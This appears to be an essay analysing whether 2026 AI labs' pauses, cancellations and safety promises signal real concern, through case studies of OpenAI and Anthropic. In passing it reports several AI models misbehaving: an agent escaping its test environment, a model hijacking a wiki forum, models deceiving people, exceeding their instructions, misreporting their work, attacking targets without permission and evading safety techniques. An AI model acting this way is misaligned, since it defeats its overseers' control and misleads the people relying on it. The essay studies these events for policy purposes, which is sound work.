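With a modest audience, the 21 labs gain enough from the publicity to make up for everything they lose by holding back, so they hold back along with the 30 concerned labs. With a large audience, every lab holds back, so an outsider who sees a lab do so still puts the chance that it is concerned at 30 percent, as she did before.

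A government may still prefer the bottom row, where all 100 labs hold back, compared with 30 when nobody is watching. Bénabou and Tirole find that publicity generally encourages good deeds. They cite Switzerland, where the introduction of voting by mail made voting easier but also hid who had done their civic duty. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities. A policy of praising labs for caution could make AI safer but also make it harder to tell which labs hold back out of concern for safety.

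### The problem of being seen

The top row of the table shows the problem with this test. Restraint that nobody sees is perfect evidence of concern, but it can't inform anyone. Charities face the same problem with anonymous gifts. People admire these gifts most, yet they typically make up less than 1 percent of donations, even though they earn the same tax deduction as named ones.

M affects a lab's choice only through what the lab expects. If a lab decides to hold back expecting little publicity, and outsiders find out anyway, they can learn almost as much as they would from the anonymous donor. So an outsider should ask how the news got out.

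Restraint is most convincing when someone other than the lab reveals it, but OpenAI announced its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company "told Axios first" on August 7, 2026 that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra and would slow the model's development. OpenAI says it decided to treat Astra as potentially critical that same day. The slowdown may have been sincere, since OpenAI's safety rules required the extra precautions, but the company clearly expected people to hear about it.

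Outsiders must rely on the lab's word most when it pauses training, because no product disappears from the market. When OpenAI announced its second pause on September 25, ChatGPT and its paid service for developers kept running as usual, as 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted, so outsiders who doubted the announcement had no visible evidence to check. Evaluators who work inside a lab could confirm such a pause if the lab doesn't control what they publish.

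Restraint is also better evidence when it becomes public late, because the lab has gone without the credit in the meantime and the news no longer helps it sell the product. OpenAI's statement of August 18 is a mild example, because the two-week training pause it described was already over. Anthropic's restraint with Claude in 2022 is a stronger one, since the CSET report that praised it came out the following year. But a lab can plan to take the credit later, and it can choose which past decisions to reveal. Ten stories of caution are weak evidence if the lab did not also disclose ten occasions when it released a model against its researchers' advice.

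Late disclosure of harm should count against a lab. OpenAI took weeks to disclose that one of its models had taken over a German wiki forum for agents to exchange messages, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The company was dealing with the Hugging Face attack at the time, and investigating an incident takes longer than announcing a slowdown. Still, a lab that announces its caution within a day but takes weeks to disclose its accidents is behaving as a publicity-seeker would. OpenAI was faster in September, when it reported an agent's escape from its test environment after five days.

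A lab can also make an embarrassing admission, so that M is small or negative. But many admissions make the lab's models look capable. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that its models were "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. That is alarming, but a customer who wants an agent for difficult work could read it as a recommendation. An outsider should therefore separate the parts of an admission that would attract customers from the parts that would put them off.

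She should also ask whether the lab had a choice about disclosing the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, could have described it publicly, so staying silent might have hurt OpenAI. However, an expert told Scientific American that some companies might have been less forthcoming.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026, for an embarrassing reason but at a conspicuous time, which makes the cancellation a good case for this test.

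Eight days earlier, one of OpenAI's agents had got around the network limits of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes. On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused the training of its latest models, and three days later it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. A meeting between AI executives and President Trump was the same day as the conference. Beaumont wrote that technology companies were under new pressure at the time to answer for the misuse of their models.

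OpenAI said that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and was more inclined to go beyond its instructions, whereas a lab that wanted to advertise would have said that the model was too capable. OpenAI's account did include some boasting. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected a major improvement in how well the model worked without help. According to Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI's Saachi Jain spoke of a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness", which makes overstepping sound like too much diligence. Even so, a lab can't make a selling point of an agent that misreports its own work.

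The admission also reflected badly on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. It had invented identities to deceive developers and argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews. Customers who read both pieces of news had reason to worry about the whole family of models. (The report also made OpenAI's candor cheaper, since some of the bad news was coming out anyway.)

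*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that OpenAI was not merely trying to excite investors and the public, because some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, the cancellation would spoil the developer conference, and investors seemed to dislike the talk of dangerous models. OpenAI would have known about the investors' reaction before it made the announcement.

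The timing is harder to interpret. A company that polices itself in public has a better argument against regulation, and the eve of a White House meeting is a good time to make it. But Trump had said only days before that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so slowing down was unlikely to impress him. The timing relative to the conference is also ambiguous. A company that cared only about appearances might have waited until it was over, or might have wanted to release the bad news before reporters could ask about it on stage.

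The Wall Street Journal published the story first, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day, according to Ray. How the Journal got the story matters a good deal. If somebody leaked it, OpenAI may have made the decision without expecting much publicity, which makes the cancellation better evidence of concern. The admission would then deserve little credit, because OpenAI could hardly have denied the story. If OpenAI gave the Journal the story, it deserves credit for candor because it chose to embarrass itself, but the cancellation is weaker evidence of concern because OpenAI made the decision knowing that it would publicize it.

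OpenAI didn't need to gain much from the publicity to cover its loss. It gave up an upgrade but kept selling its other products, including GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, which it had launched that same month. It planned to build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 in November. R was therefore roughly what the upgrade would have added to sales over a month or two, minus what a dishonest agent would have cost in refunds and lost customers.

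The embarrassing content makes advertising an unlikely main motive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI acted out of concern for others. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli found it peculiar that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports the cancellation, but it also suggests that a lab acting for commercial reasons might have cancelled too. Fazl Barez, another researcher quoted there, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope, and asked for independent oversight of such decisions.

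Suppose an outsider thinks a concerned lab would cancel such a model with probability 0.9 and a commercial lab with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, so if she started out 30 percent confident that the lab is concerned, she should now be about 44 percent confident. OpenAI could help her by publishing the test results. If they showed that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users only slightly more than a model already on sale, a commercial lab would probably have released it, and the cancellation would be much stronger evidence of concern.

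### What a lab expected and what it got

A lab that seems to give up a lot by holding back may gain even more from the publicity. Critics can then say that holding back was good for business, as they did after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, because these would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts what followed. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full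 court to rehear the case.

Consumer demand for Claude, however, reportedly rose after the dispute became public. If the new subscribers brought in more than the government had paid, Anthropic made money by refusing. But, as with Claude in 2022, the lab's expectations matter more than the result, and Anthropic had to decide before it knew how consumers or judges would respond.

A lab can expect to lose money by refusing such a demand and still end up richer. Suppose, using invented figures, that it sees a 50 percent chance of losing only its contract, worth $100 million, and a 40 percent chance of losing all its government business, worth $500 million. It sees a 10 percent chance that large companies will shun it too, at a cost of $5 billion. Its expected loss is $750 million. It also sees a 20 percent chance that the quarrel will win it customers worth $1 billion, an expected gain of $200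 million, so the expected net cost of refusing is $550 million. If it then loses its government business but wins the customers, it ends up $500 million richer, and an outsider who looks only at the result will think it gave up nothing.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how likely the company thought it was to gain from the publicity. A skeptic could argue that it foresaw the public sympathy, since few consumers like the idea of mass surveillance. But it could hardly have been confident about how a conflict with the federal government would end, and the result is still uncertain. In its share prospectus (Form S-1) of October 2026, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. The dispute is therefore better evidence of principle than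 the rise in demand would suggest. A second, similar refusal would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic would have learned from the first that consumers might reward it.

### Customers and recruits

M is a sum over several audiences, and the same announcement can please one of them and annoy another.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, sympathizes with people who take Anthropic's warnings for marketing, but he thinks the company sincerely believes what it says about safety. In his view, this belief keeps justifying decisions that also suit its business. For example, Anthropic keeps Fable data to prevent misuse, and that data could one day help train better models. He expects the company to restrict developers' direct access to its models in the name of safety while it sells more finished products to end users. He calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that every such policy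 is also good for business.

If Thompson is right, it is a mistake to look for sincerity, because a company whose principles are always profitable never has to choose between principle and profit, and we can't tell from its conduct which it would choose. The informative cases are those where customers are likely to object. When Anthropic launched Fable in June 2026, it said it would quietly make the model worse at helping to develop other advanced language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so it stood to lose very little, and the rule would hamper its competitors most. Anthropic said its reason was that other developers might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. But the rule served Anthropic's commercial interest so well that it is almost no evidence of concern for safety.

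That episode also complicates the case for invisible restraint, which resembles an anonymous gift only when the people it affects would approve of it. Anthropic disclosed the policy in its technical report on the model but planned to hide each instance from the user. Thompson thought Anthropic's willingness to degrade its product silently had confirmed some of its critics' worst fears. Anthropic soon changed the policy so that users would see when Fable passed a request to a weaker model.

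Recruits may be worth more to a lab than its customers' admiration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If a lab's restraint attracts 20 researchers, each worth $5 million more to it than the person it would otherwise have hired, the lab gains $100 million. That would offset more than a quarter of the $350 million that Anthropic may have lost by withholding Mythos.

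Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting his company as a good influence, but his claim that its safety practices help recruitment also weakens his case that its restraint is costly. The stronger the effect on recruitment, the more reason a purely commercial lab has to adopt the same practices. Amodei wants other labs to do so, and calls this a "Race to the Top". If the race succeeds, concerned and commercial labs will behave alike, which will make the public safer but tell outsiders less about any lab's motives.

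Unlike other audiences, recruits eventually see inside the lab. An engineer who joins a lab for its caution will find out within months whether managers listen to the safety team, and can leave and say why. A commercial lab that fakes concern therefore benefits from each recruit for less time than a concerned lab, which keeps its people. This makes M larger for the concerned lab and helps separate the two despite the publicity. It works only if staff are free to speak after they leave and don't have too much money tied up in the company's shares.

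A lab may also hold back to repair its standing among people it hopes to hire. In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would slow its work on new models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally, had grown more critical of it. That gave Anthropic a selfish reason to slow down, although a company may also slow down because its critics have convinced it that they are right.

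### Investors

In its share prospectus, Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on threats to its business. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that some people within the company shared this concern. It warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned might decline. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a serious accident.

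These statements are weak evidence of motive, even though they might have frightened buyers away when Anthropic was trying to sell them shares. Companies list risks mainly for legal protection. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out, but will find it harder to sue over one that it described at length. A commercial lab with the same models and lawyers would have printed much the same warnings. The prospectus also contains some advertising, such as the statement that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code.

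The share price seems to measure how much investors value restraint. On November 30, the day Anthropic announced its slowdown, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. They closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) put the day's increase in the company's value at $190 billion and reported that some analysts credited the safety measures.

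In principle, investors' reaction is the closest we can get to measuring N directly. If they learn only that a lab will hold back, its value should change by their estimate of M + K − R, which equals −N. A rise would mean that they expect the lab to profit from holding back. If the lab's managers expected the same, a lab with no concern for anyone would also have held back.

But one day's price can't support that conclusion, because other things moved it too. The Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent that Monday, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 percent. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which probably drew attention to the abilities of Anthropic's models. The week before, the shares had fallen below their offer price of $83, so some buyers were looking for a bargain.

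On Friday, November 27, the last trading day before the announcement, the shares rose 10.98 percent while the Nasdaq rose 2.31 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally move twice as far as the index, the market explains about 4.6 points of Friday's rise and 2.9 points of Monday's, which leaves 6.4 points unexplained on Friday and 13 on Monday. Since the shares had an unexplained rise of about 6 points without any news of a slowdown, Monday's 13 points could also have little to do with the slowdown. The assumption that the shares move twice as far as the index is uncertain too, because Monday was only their seventh day of trading.

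About half of Monday's rise came after early trading, when investors already knew about the slowdown. The size of the increase is also suspicious, because $190 billion was more than eleven times Anthropic's sales for the whole third quarter, far too much for the goodwill from a short delay. By Thursday the shares had reached a record, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) connected that day's trading with cryptography and didn't mention the slowdown.

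Even if the announcement caused the rise in share price, it may have done so by showing investors that Anthropic was further ahead than they had thought, just as a large gift to charity suggests that the donor is rich. The slowdown itself would still have cost Anthropic money. To separate the effect of the slowdown from the effect of revealing the lead, an outsider would need to see how the share price responded to several announcements, including some that a lab made when everyone already knew how far ahead it was.

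Anthropic also could not have counted on its shares rising. Two months earlier, investors had seemed to react badly to OpenAI's warnings about its own models, and Anthropic, a newly listed company whose shares had just fallen below their offer price, had reason to fear the same. The jump on November 30 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic slowed down to please the market. That motive will be harder to dismiss next time, because Anthropic's managers have now seen its shares rise on the day of such an announcement.

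## Fourth test: did the lab bind itself in advance?

A lab that holds back a finished model usually has a fair idea of what it is giving up, whereas one that promises to hold back in some future situation commits itself before it knows how profitable the model will be or what its rivals will be selling. A commercial lab should find such a promise less attractive than a concerned lab does, because the commercial lab is more likely to want to break it later, but this is true only if breaking it would hurt the lab.

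### What a promise costs

In the earlier example, a commercial lab that promised to hold back and kept its word ended up $15 million worse off than if it had stayed free to release. But such a lab could instead break the promise and risk that somebody notices, proves the breach and penalizes it. Or it could announce a new policy without the promise and put up with the complaints. It will choose whichever of these three options costs it least, so the promise costs it only that much.

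The table gives three examples, in millions of dollars. All three assume that a proven breach would cost the lab $50 million in lost customers, lost staff and fines, and that outsiders would prove 80% of breaches of a clear promise but only 10% of breaches of a vague one.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Expected cost of breaking it | Cost of revising it | What the promise costs a commercial lab |
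|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and hard to revise | 15 | 40 | 50 | 15 |
| Vague | 15 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Clear but easy to revise | 15 | 40 | 3 | 3 |

The promise costs a concerned lab nothing in any row. If making the promise earns a lab $10 million of goodwill, the commercial lab will make the vague promise or the easily revised one, but not the one in the top row. So only the top-row promise gives an outsider evidence about which kind of lab made it.

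For any commitment, then, an outsider should ask who can detect a breach, who can change the rule, and what a breach costs.

A concerned lab may want a way out of its promise too, because some models are so profitable that even a concerned lab would rather release them. Withdrawing an absolute promise later wouldn't prove that the lab was commercial all along.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and set out the safeguards a model at each level would need. Under the policy, if Anthropic became able to train more dangerous models before it had the safeguards for them, it would pause until it had caught up. This applied whatever other developers did, except in an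 extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly.

Outsiders would have struggled to detect a breach. Anthropic ran the tests that decided a model's level and judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough, and nobody outside the company could see a training run start. Anthropic could also change the rule, though its board had to consult a group of outside trustees, who had no veto, and publish any change before acting on it. No law penalized a breach in 2023, so the penalty would have come from employees and customers who had believed the promise.

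Anthropic loosened the policy in several steps. In October 2024 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic applied the third level as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it.

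Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to stop. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the most demanding safeguards into the second category. It still promised to delay development if it had a significant lead and faced a serious risk of catastrophe, but only until it lost the lead or could make a strong case that it had contained the risk. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was still willing to burn a lead but no longer willing to drop out of the race. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of the reports in some cases.

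Critics objected that the promise had been valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive, and that Anthropic withdrew it just as that situation was becoming likely. People had relied on the promise, including employees who took jobs at Anthropic because of it. The remaining promise to delay is also vaguer, since Anthropic decides whether it is in the lead and whether the risk is serious.

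Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that the company wouldn't help anyone if it stopped training models while its competitors went ahead. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer study the most advanced models. Another defense is that voluntary policies were always partly a way to try out rules that governments could later adopt, and they can serve that purpose without being strictly binding.

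Kaplan's argument is strong for misuse that rivals' models would make possible anyway, but weak for the danger that Anthropic's own model will misbehave. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise, since the emergency exception shows that Anthropic had already thought about reckless competitors in 2023.

Anthropic's sales give some idea of what revising its 2023 promise cost it. Its annualized revenue grew by more than half between the end of February and April, so customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers, though sympathy over its quarrel with the Pentagon in the same weeks may have hidden some losses. Measured by sales, the promise belonged in the bottom row of the table, and people who treated it as binding had overestimated how much revising it would cost Anthropic.

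### Revising a promise and breaking it

Secretly breaking a promise is much stronger evidence against a lab than openly withdrawing it. A lab that withdraws a promise openly gives up the credit for it and lets others plan accordingly, while a secret breach lets the lab keep credit it no longer deserves.

Suppose an outsider is 30 percent confident that a lab is concerned. She thinks that under the competitive pressure of 2026, a concerned lab would have withdrawn a promise like Anthropic's with probability 0.5 and a commercial lab with probability 0.9. If she sees the lab withdraw it, her confidence should fall to about 19 percent. She also thinks a concerned lab would have secretly broken the promise with probability 0.05 and a commercial lab with probability 0.3. If she instead caught the lab doing that, her confidence should fall from 30 to about 7 percent. These probabilities are guesses,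 but she would have to change them a great deal before withdrawing the promise lowered her confidence more than secretly breaking it.

It also matters whether the lab revises a rule before or after it knows the rule will bind. Anthropic changed its policy in February. By November it had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Earlier versions of the policy had required much stronger security for models past such a threshold, so the old promise might have forced Anthropic to stop that autumn. An outsider would want to know how clearly its managers foresaw this in February.

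Even a well-justified revision makes a lab's next promise less credible, because everyone has seen how easily the lab got out of the last one. A lab could regain some credibility by making its rules slower to change. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 that any loosening would take effect only after a year, it could still have responded to its competitors, but the looser rules in version 3 would not have taken effect until February 2027.

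### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter to help a competitor may be the largest sacrifice any lab has promised. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger, it says, would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

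OpenAI was a nonprofit when it made this promise. Keeping the promise now could mean giving up its main business, but breaking it would do the company almost no harm, because OpenAI decides which projects are safety-conscious and how close they are to building AGI. Some people would say that Anthropic already qualifies, but OpenAI can reply that Anthropic is neither careful enough nor clearly ahead, and nobody could prove otherwise. The Charter therefore reveals very little about OpenAI in 2026, though it may have revealed something in 2018, when OpenAI had less to lose.

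### Evaluators inside the lab

Outsiders can't detect most breaches because they can't see inside a lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed to solve this by giving outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether a lab follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to admitting them whether or not other labs did.

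In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they received company equipment and workspace. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its results. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details. Other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

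These terms made a difference on November 5, when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It used that right and published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

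Readers therefore have to take METR's conclusions partly on trust. That may be enough when a promise is clear. If Anthropic promises not to use a new model for a certain purpose for two weeks, METR can report whether Anthropic did so without revealing secrets. It is harder to trust METR's conclusion about whether a model is safe enough, because that is a matter of judgment, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

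In mid-November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Four organizations are harder to influence than one, but a breach could fall outside all four scopes. And if OpenAI claimed to have paused training and an assessor found that it hadn't, a report delayed by two months would come too late for a rival that had paused in response.

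The communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks arrangements like these don't work at all without a government behind them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that supervisors sit inside banks only because the state requires it, and that banks cooperate because the state can impose enormous fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and that if they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in the company. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

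METR has more money than Karpf's argument suggests. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay about 175 people $400,000 each for a year. It still can't match the eight- or nine-figure pay that labs offer their top engineers. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. An outsider would need a list of METR's donors to determine whether its money comes from people with a stake in Anthropic.

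Karpf's point about punishment is more serious. METR can't fine Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. But evaluators can make a promise more binding without the power to punish. In the table, breaking a vague promise has an expected cost of only $5 million, because outsiders would prove one breach in ten. If evaluators had a clear rule to check and caught four breaches in five, the expected cost would rise to $40 million, and the commercial lab would keep its promise. But if a proven breach cost the lab only $10 million, it would break its promise even if it was certain to be caught. Embedded evaluators are therefore most useful where a lab's reputation is worth more than the model it is tempted to release, and Karpf is right that they aren't enough when the model is worth more.

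### The steps of November 30, 2026

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would slow down in several ways. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Constantin adds that Anthropic has paused the general release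 of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

By waiting 14 days, Anthropic does more than it had told investors to expect. A month earlier, as Mowshowitz read its share prospectus, it had presented slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together, and embedded evaluators as the only step it would take alone. It had also described self-improving AI as central to its business plan and warned that it would lose to rivals without it. Even a short wait slows the development of something Anthropic had told investors it needed.

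But Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap as a sign of the pressure on labs to keep up with competitors. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. A lab falls behind if it waits while its rivals don't, so even a lab concerned about safety would choose a shorter wait for itself than it wants for everyone. A lab acting for commercial reasons would make the same choice, so the gap is little use as evidence.

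Two papers estimate how much the measures would slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from Lifland's organization, the AI Futures Project, so their results aren't independent of Lifland's. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

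By these estimates, the 14-day wait is more than a gesture, since it achieves nearly 30 percent of the delay of a 60-day wait in less than a quarter of the time. The six-week postponement of pretraining seems to matter much less. Lifland's model suggests that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is somewhat too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing in the meantime, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a report that Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

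These estimates measure lost progress, not lost profit. The postponement may save Anthropic money for a while, because pretraining needs many chips, which Anthropic can use to serve customers until January. Anthropic also lost less ground to its closest rival than it might have. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI announced it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model.

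The 14-day wait binds Anthropic only loosely. METR's staff may be able to detect a breach, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research is meant to improve capabilities. The second is hard to judge, because a better way to make a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. Anthropic can also change the rule whenever it likes. Amodei calls it an experiment, so ending it would cause little embarrassment, though he also said the wait might get longer. The promise would be much harder to break quietly if Anthropic published its definitions and let METR report each time a wait began and ended.

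The postponed pretraining has a similar weakness. Anthropic says it will wait beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security, but only Anthropic knows what would satisfy it. If it named the security tests it wanted to pass before starting, outsiders could learn something in January from whether it waited for the results.

### Who controls the company

Whether a company keeps a promise also depends on who is in charge when the promise becomes expensive to keep. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against profit. It also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give the trust's trustees a growing say in who sits on Anthropic's board. These trustees, whom the board had to consult about the 2023 policy, have no financial stake in the company.

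The prospectus shows that the trust has less power than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders hold a special "Class F" share that lets them largely run the company for as long as they like, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. The trust will take control only once enough founders have left. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general rather than for AI safety.

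This arrangement protects Anthropic's promises from its shareholders. An impatient investor can't force the company to release a model or replace Amodei with someone who will. That makes restraint easier to sustain and removes one way a lab's motives could change. But if the founders themselves decide that a promise has become too burdensome, the trust can't hold them to it.

Employees could help or hurt. Some are very worried about Anthropic's unreleased models, but many own shares, and since November they have been able to see every day what those shares are worth.

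Even formal power over a company may not be enough. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it had to take him back after most of the staff threatened to leave. A trust that wanted to stop Anthropic's founders from releasing a profitable model would need the staff's support. The founders could bind Anthropic more tightly by giving the trust a veto, which they could not revoke by themselves, over any loosening of the safety policy.

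### Laws and lobbying

A legal duty binds a lab much better than its own policy does, because a lab can't easily change the law and the state can punish violations. But once the law requires every lab to adopt a safeguard, observers can't learn anything about a lab's motives from its compliance, so they have to look at what it does beyond the legal minimum.

Before a law passes, however, lobbying for it can be evidence that a lab cares about safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the law would cost the lab and how much the lab's support raises the law's chance of passing. If a bill would cost a lab $500 million, and the lab's support raises the bill's chance of passing from 5 to 6 percent, that support has an expected cost of only $5 million. And if the law would cost rivals more, supporting it could be profitable. Karpf accuses Anthropic of this, arguing that it wants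 the government to make everyone adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a fair example of a law that a lab could support without giving up much. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it about three weeks before Newsom signed it, while others in the industry were lobbying against it. By then Anthropic already had a published safety policy and had been reporting on its models' risks. The maximum fine is also small for a company of its size, at $1 million per violation, or about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was at least asking for rules that would apply to itself, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more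 than $500 million in annual revenue, and it was well above that threshold. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites such exemptions as a way to spare smaller firms, although startups doubt that the exemptions spare them.

SB 53 makes a lab's commitments somewhat more binding. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, and a developer that changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. However, Anthropic put its legal duties into a separate compliance framework and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California can therefore punish Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but Anthropic can still revise the Responsible Scaling Policy, as it did in February 2026.

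A federal law could hurt Anthropic far more. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei extended this to training models and using them inside a company. Such a law could stop Anthropic's most valuable projects, and the government had already shown that it was willing to act against the company by forcing Fable offline in June. But Amodei also wants a well-defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic might prefer that to another abrupt order like the one in June. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgment calls while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature.

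Amodei's views on state laws and lawsuits are also informative because they go against Anthropic's commercial interests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that cared only about profit would usually want a single national rulebook and as much protection from lawsuits as it could get.

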